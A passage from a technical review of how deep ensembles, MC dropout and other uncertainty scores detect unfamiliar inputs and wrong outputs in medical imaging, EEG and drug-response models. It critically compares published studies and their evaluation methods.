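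## Radiographs, ultrasound, pathology slides and brain signals: mixed results for ensembles and dropout

The benchmark of 24 detectors left out plain deep ensembles and MC dropout, but several teams have tested them on medical images, brain signals and cancer cells. Results range from barely better than guessing to clearly useful, and neither method is consistently better. The results seem to depend largely on what the network learned to predict and whether the abnormality changes anything the network uses to make that prediction.

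### Fractures that the X-ray does not show

Raisuddin, Vaattovaara and colleagues (2021), in *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection*, trained networks on 3,873 X-rays from 1,946 examinations at Oulu University Hospital in Finland. None of these patients had needed a CT scan for diagnosis. The networks' AUROC for finding fractures was 0.99 on 207 ordinary emergency cases and 0.84 on 105 difficult cases, where the X-ray had been inconclusive and a CT scan had settled the diagnosis.

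To test whether uncertainty could flag the difficult cases, they trained a separate deep ensemble of nine networks and scored each case by the variance of the predictions. The ensemble separated difficult cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.62 (confidence interval 0.56 to 0.68), and smaller ensembles did no better. The networks started from random weights, not weights pretrained on photographs, so that they would differ more. This may have lowered their accuracy somewhat.

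Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the difficult cases were OOD or only hard. They are OOD by origin, because the training set excluded such patients. But they came from the same hospital, and an X-ray of a fractured wrist can look exactly like an X-ray of a healthy one. Two radiologists who found 99% and 100% of the fractures in the ordinary cases found only 40% in the difficult ones. If the fracture isn't visible in the image, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and we have no reason to expect the ensemble members to disagree.

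Even a perfect detector of wrong diagnoses, which scored every wrong diagnosis 1 and every right one 0, would have had an AUROC of only 0.54 at separating the difficult cases from the ordinary ones. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that the main fracture model misdiagnosed about 15 of the 105 difficult cases and about 14 of the 207 ordinary ones. An AUROC of 0.62 could therefore come from a useless warning system or a fairly good one.

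Raisuddin and colleagues designed the experiment to rule out distribution shift as the cause of the drop in accuracy, but also interpreted the low AUROC as a weakness of the ensemble. The AUROC cannot support both conclusions, because a small shift and a poor detector would each produce a low value. The safest interpretation is that the difficult cases are near-OOD at most and that the ensemble barely distinguished them from in-distribution cases.

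### How the training task limits what uncertainty can register

Most comparisons keep the clinical model fixed and vary the uncertainty method. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) also varied the classification task. They used almost 9,000 fetal ultrasound images from one collection, SONAI, showing the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. Some networks learned to identify the view, the task of clinical interest. Others learned to predict the scanner model, the type of image (a single picture, a split picture or colour Doppler) or the mother's body-mass-index group. Details such as scanner and image type are stored with each image, so a hospital can obtain these labels with almost no effort.

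The team combined each task with eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds, which gave 160 networks. The methods included the entropy of a single network, MC dropout, two scores based on density in the hidden representation, and a lightweight ensemble (one network with several output heads). The team used four sets of images as OOD data.

| OOD images | What differs from the training images | Task that gave the best detection |
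|---|---|---|
| BCNatal | Another site, similar scanners | Scanner |
| African dataset | Less advanced scanners, lower image quality | Scanner |
| SONAI (Other) | Other views of the fetus | View, by a wide margin |
| BCNatal (Other) | Other views and another site | Scanner, slightly ahead of view |

For the first two sets, the scanner task worked best with almost every uncertainty method, so changing the method would not have compensated for choosing the wrong task. Wong and colleagues suggest that scanner networks also did well on BCNatal (Other) because some of its images came from different probes or protocols.

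An invented example shows how a task can hide a shift. Suppose each image has two properties, its anatomy and its graininess, and graininess is unrelated to the view. Networks trained to predict the view don't need graininess, so training pushes its weight towards zero in all of them. For a familiar brain image, three ensemble members might give logits of 4 + 0.1g, 4 and 4 − 0.1g, where g is the graininess. At g = 0 they all predict a probability of 0.982. At g = 3, far outside the training data, they still nearly agree, predicting 0.987, 0.982 and 0.976. Better sampling from the posterior would not help much, because the data already show that graininess is irrelevant to the view.

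A network that learns to distinguish two scanners whose images have graininess g = −1 and g = 1 has to use graininess. If its logit is 4g, images from those scanners get probabilities near 0.02 or 0.98 and an entropy of 0.13 bits. An image from a third scanner with g = 0.2 gets a probability of 0.69 and an entropy of 0.89 bits, which would stand out. But at g = 3 the logit is 12 and the entropy is almost zero, as in the saturation argument. Learning the scanner task therefore makes the network sensitive to the shift but doesn't guarantee that its uncertainty will rise.

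Density scores in a learned representation have the same weakness, as in the example where a distance score barely separated dogs from cats. Wong and colleagues cite a 2021 chest X-ray study by Berger and colleagues that used fractures as the OOD cases for a classifier of enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs. A fracture need not affect either finding, so training does little to make the classifier represent it.

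Running a scanner classifier beside the clinical model helps detect that the images have changed, but is less useful for deciding which predictions to trust. The view classifiers were less accurate on BCNatal images than on SONAI images, and less accurate still on the African images. When the team let the classifier abstain on the most uncertain images, using uncertainty from the view task generally gave higher accuracy on the rest than using uncertainty from the scanner task. A poor scanner can still produce a clearly recognisable image of a femur, which abstaining based on scanner uncertainty will discard.

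The ensemble in this study does not represent deep ensembles well because its heads share nearly all of the network, so they have learned to discard mostly the same information. Fully separate networks might differ more, although they would still have learned the same task from the same images.

Pathology has a more extreme case of a network that ignores part of its input. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue from either ordinary stained slides or infrared images with ten channels of chemical information. They then replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum, which removes all tissue structure, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, compared with more than 20 points when they did the same to the stained slides. The infrared networks had evidently learned little about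 structure, because the chemical signal alone was enough to fit most of the training images.

This also affected the uncertainty estimates. Oh and colleagues computed 11 epistemic scores from single networks and discarded the images with the highest values. For every score, the remaining predictions were less well calibrated for infrared images than for stained ones. They think unfamiliar tissue often differs in subtle structure, such as gland shape, which the infrared networks hardly represent. They used MC dropout and a five-head ensemble only to improve accuracy, by 2.7 and 3.2 points respectively, so the study does not show whether either would detect an unusual slide.

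### Brain signals that are uncertain to begin with

A motor-imagery interface records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and turns imagined movements into commands. It should issue no command when the user does something it has not learned. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) simulated such unfamiliar input by training a small network for each person on three of four movements and testing it on all four, with half of the test signals coming from the movement left out. They left out each movement in turn for every person in three public datasets, two of imagined movements and one (Schirrmeister2017) of real ones.

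The ensemble had five members, and MC dropout used 50 passes through one network. The table gives median detection AUROCs. The last row shows how well a single network distinguished the three familiar movements.

| Method | BNCI2014 (9 people) | Schirrmeister2017 (12 people) | Stieger2021 (62 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
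| MC dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Nearest neighbour in the representation | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| Density in the representation | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| Classification AUROC, familiar movements | 0.837 | 0.958 | 0.912 |

Averaged over the datasets, MC dropout beat the single network by 0.074 and the ensemble by 0.052, both statistically significant differences. A sentence in the paper's appendix lists the single network's score as the best, but the numbers below it contradict this. The ensemble beat the single network by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mulder and colleagues recommend both methods, but the case for the ensemble is weak because it needs five times the training for a gain that may be due to chance.

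Most of MC dropout's lead comes from the Schirrmeister2017 data, where keeping dropout on during prediction raised the same network's score from 0.545 to 0.737. The paper does not explain why. One guess is that a network trained on 128 channels and only 120 trials per movement becomes far too confident, and that dropout partly corrects this while an ensemble of equally overconfident networks might not. A gain this large in one dataset of 12 people needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

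The weak results overall have a clearer cause, noise in the familiar signals. Suppose one person's recordings are hard to read, and a network gives a familiar movement probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The entropy is 1.35 bits, and the maximum for three movements is 1.58. An unfamiliar movement with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 has an entropy of 1.49 bits, hardly more. For a second person, whose familiar movements get 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is only 0.33 bits, so the same unfamiliar movement is easy to detect.

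This fits the finding that detection was better where classification was better. In Stieger2021, the rank correlation between the two was 0.83 for MC dropout and 0.75 for the ensemble. Part of the correlation comes from using predictive entropy as the detection score, as was done for MC dropout. The pattern also did not hold across datasets. Schirrmeister2017 had the best classification, but the ensemble's detection AUROC there was only 0.58. A test with mutual information would also have been informative.

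In Stieger2021, rest and moving both hands were easier to detect than moving the left or right hand alone. Left-hand and right-hand signals are roughly mirror images, whereas rest produces little activity and moving both hands produces perhaps twice the usual amount.

The distance and density scores did not fix the detection failures here, although they had done so for patients from another hospital database. The team had even tuned the nearest-neighbour score on the first participant's unfamiliar movements, an advantage that the ensemble and MC dropout did not have. A new movement by the same person, recorded through the same electrodes, is more like the intensive-care benchmark's unfamiliar age groups than its second database.

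### Retinal photographs from other clinics

Ensembles look better in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation for detection of long-tailed and unseen conditions* (Rezaei, Näppi and colleagues, 2023). The ID data were 2,357 retinal photographs, 956 of them from patients with glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The OOD data were 800 retinal photographs from REFUGE, which came from other clinics with different patients and equipment. The organ, the disease and the type of picture stay the same, so the test resembles moving a model to a new clinic.

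| Method | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.680 | 0.698 | 0.722 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.744 | 0.726 | 0.750 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.769 | 0.780 | 0.781 |
| Bayesian ensemble | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.794 |

A single model scored 0.684. The members are generative adversarial networks, in which one network (the generator) produces an output and others (the critics) learn to evaluate it. The Bayesian ensemble, the team's own method, trains one generator against three critics and multiplies the weights by random noise to obtain several predictions.

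The plain ensemble matches the method proposed by Rezaei and colleagues at two and five members and trails it by only 0.013 at ten, although they stress their method's advantage. Going from one model to two adds 0.085, by far the largest gain. The study is therefore better evidence for training separate networks than for the refinement it proposes. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, scores between MC dropout and the plain ensemble, which also supports training separate networks.

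Unlike the benefit of Bayes by Backprop in intensive care, this one did not come with worse diagnosis. With ten members, the plain ensemble raised the glaucoma F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, from 84.4% to 86.3%. MC dropout lowered it to 81.7%.

An AUROC of 0.78 is still well short of reliable detection, and it comes from one pair of datasets. Photographs from different equipment may differ in sharpness, colour or framing, and the study does not compare its result with a simple measure of these properties. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether 0.78 is a strong result or a weak one on datasets that are easy to tell apart.

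### Ensemble disagreement on cancer cells

The most favourable evidence comes from preclinical work. In *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026) used the activity of 2,089 genes and a description of a drug's chemical structure to predict how strongly the drug inhibits cancer cells in the laboratory. The output was the logarithm of the IC50, the concentration at which the drug reaches half its maximum effect, so the task was regression rather than classification.

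Their ensemble has ten networks, and each network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the response. The total variance splits into two parts:

(1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where M is the number of networks and μ̄ is the average of their means. The first part is the noise that the networks expect in the measurement, and the second is their disagreement. To make the members differ more, the team also gave each one a different resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that resampling made performance worse, but here the ensemble was about as accurate as a single network.

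In the tests on real shifts, the models trained on one large screen of cell lines, CTRPv2, and then made predictions for data from other projects.

| New data | What changed | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| GDSC screen, gene activity from the same source as in training | Mainly the cell population | Weak, AUROC about 0.6 |
| BeatAML | Laboratory and cells, now leukaemia samples taken from patients | All methods flagged it |
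| GDSC screen, its own gene measurements | Population, laboratory and measuring technology | All methods flagged it except a single network with a predicted variance |

Prediction errors rose with the uncertainty, so these warnings would have been useful. This was not true of the intensive-care models, which predicted mortality just as well on the second database.

The BeatAML result may slightly overstate how well the ensemble detects unfamiliar data. Trained on GDSC, the ensemble had higher total uncertainty for blood cancers than for any other tissue, although the training data contained plenty of them. Leukaemia samples could therefore score high because leukaemia is hard to predict rather than because they come from a new laboratory. Comparing BeatAML only with leukaemia cell lines from the training screen would separate the two explanations. The result for the change of measuring technology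 does not have this weakness, since the GDSC lines cover many tissues.

The team also added offsets of random sign to every input feature and compared how well each score ranked predictions by their error. A ranking skill of 1 means perfect order and 0 means random order.

| Method | Ranking skill for errors | Response to artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with a predicted variance | 0.51 | Weak |
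| Ensemble of ten such networks | 0.52 | Strong, from the disagreement part |
| Random forest | 0.42 | Almost none, then a sudden rise |
| MC dropout | 0.21 | Moderate |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.03 | Strong |

Bayesian linear regression was almost useless for predicting errors but very sensitive to shifts, because its variance grows with the square of the distance from the centre of the data. The single network predicted errors well but was insensitive to shifts, because it had learned which drugs and cells give noisy results, not how to recognise new inputs. Only the ensemble did well at both tasks. However, the artificial shifts are easier to detect than they might seem, because offsets of random sign break the correlations between genes that normally rise and fall together.

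### Recognising the wrong kind of image

Some OOD tests on medical images involve a much simpler task, such as telling a retinal photograph from a chest X-ray. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, measured how simple this task is, using 61,143 images. Some were colour photographs of the retina, and the rest were brain scans, X-rays, pictures of skin and teeth, endoscopy images and other types of retinal image.

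One model was an ordinary deep network, and the other was a set of decision trees that used 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the bright area is, whether all four corners are dark and how smooth the texture looks. Both reached an AUROC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, including loading, while the network took 183.

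Both models learned from labelled examples of the wrong images, which a detector based on uncertainty does not have. The external test is not fully independent, because its two sources of non-retinal images, a skin collection and an endoscopy collection, also appear in the list of training sources. The study therefore shows that the difference between retinal and non-retinal images is easy to learn, but it does not show that the models would detect a completely new kind of wrong image. It also did not test the uncertainty of an ensemble or of MC dropout.

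Even so, the result limits what a high score on such a pair can show. If dark corners and a round outline are enough to separate retinal photographs from chest X-rays, a detector that does so may be using no other features. A poor score would be more informative, since it would mean that the uncertainty estimates failed to reflect a difference visible in a few crude measurements. A clinic can use a simple filter to catch misfiled images and judge ensembles and dropout on the images that pass it, such as a retinal photograph from an unfamiliar camera.

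### What separates the successes from the failures

The choice between an ensemble and dropout explains little of the pattern in the results. MC dropout performed best on brain signals, but the ensemble was clearly better on retinal photographs. The ensemble improved AUROC over a single network by about 0.10 on the photographs and 0.02 on the brain signals.

The kind of shift explains more. Ensembles usually responded when a new laboratory, camera or measuring technology altered many inputs at once. When the change was mainly in the population, detection was about equally poor for wrists (0.62) and cell lines (about 0.6). But a large change in how data are recorded is not enough by itself, since ensembles mostly failed to flag patients from the other intensive-care database. Judging by the ultrasound study, the reason may be that how often a nurse charts the heart rate affects a mortality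 model as little as the scanner affects a classifier of fetal views.

Noise in the familiar data, as in the brain signals, sets a further limit, at least for scores that include it.

The drug-response models also have the advantage of predicting a number on an open scale, so they are not affected by the saturation that can hide disagreement in classifiers. If Iversen and colleagues labelled their cell lines as sensitive or resistant and trained classifiers on the same data, the ensemble might do less well. None of these studies made that comparison, although the data for it are public.

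## Organ and tumour outlining: detecting a wrong result instead of an unusual scan

Segmentation means marking each pixel or voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan as organ, tumour or background. Clinicians use the outlines to measure volumes and to plan surgery or radiotherapy, so the main danger is a wrong outline that nobody notices. Several teams have therefore tested uncertainty scores for failure detection, which means finding the wrong outlines, wherever the scans come from. Ensembles do better at this than in most of the OOD tests, but their results depend heavily on how researchers combine the members' predictions into one score.

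### From millions of voxels to one score

A segmentation network gives every voxel its own probabilities, so every voxel has its own entropy. A hospital needs a single number to decide whether someone should check the scan. Simply averaging the entropy over all voxels works badly.

Suppose a network misses a lesion of 1,000 voxels in a scan of 10 million. If the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit per voxel in the lesion and zero everywhere else, the average over the scan is 0.0001 bits. In a second scan of the same size, the network outlines a large liver correctly but is slightly uncertain about the exact position of its edge, with an entropy of 0.5 bits in each of 50,000 edge voxels and zero elsewhere. This scan's average is 0.0025 bits, 25 times that of the scan with the missed lesion. If the network confidently labels the lesion as healthy tissue, with an entropy of 0.1 bits per voxel,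 the error adds only 0.00001 bits to the average.

A scan's average uncertainty mostly reflects how much edge the scan contains. One remedy is to leave out a strip along the edges. Another is to score the scan by its most uncertain block of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels. A compact missed lesion could nearly fill such a block and bring the block's average close to 1 bit, while a block with 100 voxels of liver edge averages only 0.05 bits.

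A third remedy needs several networks and ignores the voxel probabilities. It compares the finished outlines by their Dice score, which for two outlines A and B is

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

or twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the two sizes. A score of 1 means identical outlines and 0 means no overlap. The pairwise Dice score is the average over all pairs of ensemble members, which makes ten pairs for five networks. If two members each mark 400,000 liver voxels and share 392,000 of them, their Dice score is 0.98. If they each mark 1,000 lesion voxels and share 200, it is 0.2. They disagree about 16,000 voxels in the liver and only 1,600 in the lesion, so a voxel count would rank the two cases the wrong way round. The empty part of the scan doesn't enter the formula at all.

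*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared these options on five public collections of 3D scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, COVID-19 lung lesions and kidney tumours. Four of the five test sets included a shift, such as scanners from other manufacturers. The measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve. To compute it, one accepts the most confident outline, then the two most confident, and so on, and averages the error of the accepted outlines over all these stages. An outline's error is 1 minus its Dice score against an expert's outline.

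Suppose four outlines have errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. A perfect ranking gives an area of 0.335. Swapping the two worst outlines raises it only to 0.336, but swapping the two best raises it to 0.435, because the most trusted outline is now a bad one. A rank correlation would change by the same amount after either swap. Like the rejection test, this measure favours scores that set aside difficult cases, whatever makes them difficult, which is acceptable when the aim is to find bad outlines.

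An ensemble of five networks with the pairwise Dice score did best overall, and MC dropout with the same score was a close second. Plain averaging was usually among the worst ways to combine voxels, but no other way was best on every collection. With a single network, averaging was clearly better than a random order only for hearts and prostates.

A team can also avoid the single score by sending only the uncertain pixels to a person for review. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tried this on blood vessels in retinal photographs and removed about 80% of the errors by deferring 25% of the pixels. Comparing the network's outputs for flipped and rotated copies of the image located errors better than MC dropout (AUROC 0.881 against 0.722), but Maganti applied dropout only just before the output layer, so most of the network never varied. However, fragments of an image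 are awkward for a person to correct, and measuring volume requires the whole outline.

### Liver outlines from routine care

The most realistic test so far is a 2026 preprint by Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*. It studied a model already in use at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, an nnU-Net, which is a widely used type of segmentation network that configures itself to the data. The team used scans from 400 patients to set alarm thresholds, 400 for an internal test and 100 for an external one. The test scans came from 73 sites in 8 countries, although 69 sites contributed only to the external 100.

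Routine scans come without a reference outline, so people judged the results. For the threshold set, one radiologist marked an outline as a failure if at least 10% of the liver slices would need editing. For the test sets, two radiologists and a researcher in interventional radiology rated each outline from 1 to 5, and it counted as a failure if most of them gave it 3 or lower. There were 52 failures in the threshold set, 13 in the internal test set and 5 in the external test set.

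The first three scores in the table use only the network's output probabilities or logits. The last three compare the five networks that the model already runs for every scan, each trained on a different four-fifths of the training data.

| Score | AUROC, internal | Failures caught | Good outlines passed | AUROC, external | Failures caught | Good outlines passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.64 | 54% | 80% | 0.60 | 40% | 52% |
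| Energy (from the logits) | 0.55 | 31% | 85% | 0.37 | 0% | 60% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.56 | 15% | 96% | 0.47 | 20% | 83% |
| Ensemble, voxel uncertainty | 0.78 | 77% | 63% | 0.97 | 100% | 54% |
| Pairwise Dice | 0.91 | 85% | 77% | 1.00 | 100% | 76% |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 0.97 | 100% | 88% | 1.00 | 100% | 77% |

All six scores used known failures only to tune the alarm threshold and, for two of the scores, a temperature. This includes the last three, which Bennett and colleagues call "training-based". Their advantage comes from having five networks to compare. Many failures involved an enlarged left lobe, large cysts or extensive metastases, which change the boundary that the networks have to find, so it makes sense that the networks drew it differently from one another.

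On the internal scans, the same five networks gave AUROCs of 0.78, 0.91 and 0.97, depending only on the score used. The weakest score had an alarm threshold of 0.0002, which suggests that it was averaged over a mostly empty scan. The best score, which the team introduced, replaces the ordinary Dice score with the share of the outline's surface on which two members agree to within 2 mm. Because a liver is large, an outline can miss part of a lobe and still have a high Dice score, but the displaced boundary lowers the surface agreement. Members agreed almost completely on most livers, and the alarm went off when they disagreed, on average, on more than 0.33% of the surface.

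In the internal test, pairwise surface Dice would have raised about 46 false alarms along with the 13 real ones, which still means checking about 59 outlines instead of 400. In the external test, it raised about 22 false alarms for 5 failures.

Catching all 18 failures is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 81%. The preprint reports a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 because the team resampled the same failures, all of which the score had caught. The evidence that the surface version beats ordinary pairwise Dice is also weak, with a p-value of 0.032 for AUROC and no significant difference in sensitivity.

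The results also depend on how failure is defined. The radiologist who labelled the threshold set would have marked 10% of the internal and 12% of the external test outlines as failures, compared with 3% and 5% by majority vote. The surface score's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.64 on the threshold set but 0.88 on the internal test set. A score normally does best on the data used to set its threshold, so the higher test result probably arose because the majority vote counted mostly the clearer failures.

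### Better outlines and better warnings

An ensemble can make segmentation safer without giving any warning. Petrov, Malik and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Ensembles Are Robust to Occasional Catastrophic Failures of Individual DNNs*, trained ensembles to outline 21 organs in CT scans. On about 12% of the test images, at least one network produced an outlier, meaning a result in the worst 5%. The ensemble's combined outline avoided an outlier on 68% to 100% of those images, depending on the quality measure. Accuracy improved with the number of networks and levelled off at around eight to ten.

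Petrov and colleagues attribute these outlining results to the possibility that the networks fail independently, but that seems only partly right. If each of eight networks failed on a random 5% of images, at least one would fail on about 34% of images, not 12%. The lower figure suggests that the networks often fail on the same images.

A warning based on disagreement between an ensemble's networks can miss errors that they share. If all ten networks outline the spleen instead of the kidney, the result is wrong but there is no disagreement to detect. If only one does, the disagreement may trigger a warning even though the combined outline is good. Averaging tends to correct the errors on which the networks differ and leave the ones they share. An ensemble with better outlines could therefore be worse at flagging its remaining errors.

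Zenk and colleagues found a kidney tumour case in which the ensemble outlined an extra kidney and masses outside the kidneys, and its members agreed on the mistake. The kidney tumour collection was also the only one where the ensemble's confidence ranked its outlines no better than a single network's confidence ranked its own. On the other collections, the ensemble improved both the outlines and the warnings. In the liver study, all 18 failures produced enough disagreement to trigger an alarm, so shared errors may be uncommon for a large organ with a clear shape.

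They were common in Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, which tested a single network, an ensemble of five and MC dropout on outlining bleeds in CT scans of the head. When the team fed in scans of other organs, every "bleed" was false. Yet with all three methods, the confidence in these false bleeds overlapped with the confidence in real ones, so no threshold could separate them. On head scans that the team had altered, the AUROC for telling real bleeds from false ones depended on the alteration:

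| Alteration | Single network | Ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Added noise | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Skull removed | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Background value changed | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Brightness reduced | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Graham and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over each predicted bleed rather than the whole scan, so empty voxels cannot explain the failures. They did not compare the ensemble members' outlines. On scans with reduced brightness, all three methods were usually more confident about false bleeds than about real ones. The intensive-care models behaved similarly, becoming more confident as a value became more absurd.

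In the first row, the single network has a higher AUROC than the ensemble on unaltered scans because it makes many additional mistakes that it is unsure about, and these are easy to detect. A worse model can therefore appear to give better warnings, which is why Zenk and colleagues chose a measure that also counts the quality of the outlines.

### Silent failures on COVID-19 scans

González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) judged dropout much less favourably in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*. They trained an nnU-Net on 160 chest CT scans and measured the Mahalanobis distance between a new scan's features in the middle of the network and those of the training scans. They compared this distance with MC dropout, test-time augmentation (the spread of outputs over flipped copies of the scan) and several scores from a single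 output. They described deep ensembles but did not test one. The table gives detection AUROCs.

| OOD scans | Distance | MC dropout | Test-time augmentation | Maximum class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other public collections | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Simulated image artefacts | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Own hospital, COVID-19 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Own hospital, other lung diseases | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
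| Spleen scans | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

With a threshold that accepted 95% of the training scans, MC dropout also accepted 79% of the scans from the other collections, while the distance score accepted 4%. Some of the accepted scans had silent failures, which González and colleagues define as outlines with a Dice score below 0.6 and low uncertainty. These failures are dangerous because lung lesions are patchy, and even a trained radiologist may not immediately notice a wrong outline.

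On the simulated artefacts, dropout performed well below chance, possibly because the network marks fewer lesions on a degraded scan, which leaves less lesion edge and so lowers the average uncertainty. In a separate test on hippocampus MRI, increasing the number of passes from 10 to 100 lowered dropout's AUROC from 0.40 to 0.12. The extra passes may have only made a misleading signal more consistent. On prostate MRI, however, dropout detected the OOD scans perfectly.

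González and colleagues averaged every score over all voxels, which summarises dropout's output poorly, so their comparison does not test dropout alone. Zenk and colleagues later reused the same COVID-19 set-up, but switched to pairwise Dice and tested detection of wrong outlines instead of unfamiliar scans. Dropout then ranked near the top overall, and the distance detector, which ranked first on most datasets for OOD detection, was no longer among the best. On the COVID-19 scans, however, the distance score sometimes came first when they judged outlines by boundary position.

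In the 2022 study, the distance score flagged many scans from other collections that the network had outlined well, and missed familiar scans that the network had outlined badly. At the team's own hospital, it gave similar scores to patients with COVID-19 and patients with other lung diseases, although the outlines were much worse for those with other diseases.

### Detectors trained on labelled examples

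Some detectors do learn from examples. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) trained random forests to separate lung-cancer scans from scans of patients with other conditions. As few as 20 scans of each kind were enough. The forests use the segmentation network's internal features from regions around the predicted tumours, which keeps the rest of the scan from diluting the signal. The last two rows of the table show conditions absent from the forests' training data.

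| OOD scans | Forest, network features | Forest, hand-designed features | Mahalanobis distance | Maximum class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.958 | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.886 |
| Chest scans, COVID-negative | 0.933 | 0.913 | 0.845 | 0.866 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.992 | 0.957 |
| Chest scans, COVID-positive (new) | 0.947 | 0.884 | 0.712 | 0.894 |
| Breast cancer (new) | 0.973 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.919 |

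The forest and the Mahalanobis distance use the same network features, so the gap in their performance shows the value of labelled examples. The gap is largest for COVID-positive scans, but these come from the same archive as the COVID-negative scans used in training, so the forest may partly be detecting the source. The forest also performed poorly on small findings. Combining the votes of forests for several conditions, as the paper recommends for real use, missed 69% of the embolism scans with the smallest supposed tumours. The comparison includes neither a deep ensemble of segmentation networks nor MC dropout.

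This study labels scans by where they come from, not by whether their outlines are wrong. The two labels would mostly agree here, because a lung-cancer model that outlines a tumour in a patient without lung cancer has made a mistake. They would differ when the model finds no tumour, which is the correct result for these patients and happened in 10% to 34% of the scans in the four main OOD groups. Counting an empty outline as a sign of an abnormal scan nevertheless raised the AUROC for COVID-negative scans from 0.933 to 0.954.

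Detectors trained on the quality of outlines have a mixed record. Zenk and colleagues trained a network to predict an outline's Dice score from the scan and the outline. The network often came third, behind the two pairwise methods, but did much worse on COVID-19 lesions and prostates. Random forests that learned to combine voxel uncertainties helped on most collections but failed badly on prostates, which had only 26 training scans. Such detectors need examples of bad outlines, and a good model trained on a small collection produces few of them.

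### Whether failure is the right target

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should test directly whether a detector catches a classifier's errors. Papers on OOD detection usually begin by warning that a classifier may fail unnoticed, then measure whether a score separates two datasets. That test rewards a detector for flagging unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets right and for accepting familiar ones that it gets wrong. When the classes stay the same and only the images change, the definition of an outlier is also partly subjective, but whether a prediction is wrong does not depend on that definition.

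Their second complaint is that OOD studies test almost only inputs from new classes, while many real failures come from new scanners, sites or subtypes of a known class. They compared methods from four research fields under both kinds of shift, and plain maximum class probability performed best overall. Most of their images were photographs of everyday objects or wildlife, but they included one collection of pathology slides. The result did not carry over to outlining in the liver study, where the same score had AUROCs of only 0.64 and 0.60.

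The argument is convincing for a model with a defined task. A hospital that installs a liver model wants to know which outlines to correct, rather than which scans come from a new site. Jaeger and colleagues allow an exception for anomaly detection that has no defined task and may have no labels.

A practical objection is that someone has to find the failures first. For the prostate-cancer models that predict death within 13 years, a wrong prediction can take 13 years to come to light. An error in an outline may never be found, because nobody draws a reference outline once the software has drawn one. Bennett and colleagues call the manual search for failures impractical at scale. At the failure rate in their internal test, a team would have to read about 1,500 scans to find 50 failures, and might have to repeat the search whenever the model changes.

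An OOD detector does not require this work. Graham and colleagues trained theirs only on head scans, with no examples of faults. It compresses each scan into a sequence of 1,573 codes and estimates how probable that sequence is. It perfectly separated unaltered head scans from ten other kinds of scan and from head scans with a changed background or a missing skull. The three uncertainty methods had done badly on those altered head scans. The detector scored 0.49 on scans with the faintest noise. One detector can also be used with several models that take the same scans as input.

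The objection is weaker against agreement scores than against detectors trained on failures. Computing pairwise Dice requires no labels, and a hospital could review the tenth of its scans with the lowest agreement. It would need labels to learn how many failures that rule misses. When a spleen scan is sent to a lung model, no correct lesion outline exists, so detecting the wrong organ also detects a failure. A detector of unusual inputs offers little help with errors on familiar scans, and González and colleagues themselves recommend combining it with a measure of uncertainty.

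## How the design of a test exposes or hides a failure

An autoencoder trained on eICU patients scored 0.965 at recognising patients from another database and 0.500 at recognising patients from an unfamiliar age group. These scores depend on which patients the researchers defined as OOD as well as on the autoencoder. Published scores can depend just as much on how a team tuned its detector, set the alarm threshold and averaged the results. These choices can make a poor detector look good or a reasonable one look useless.

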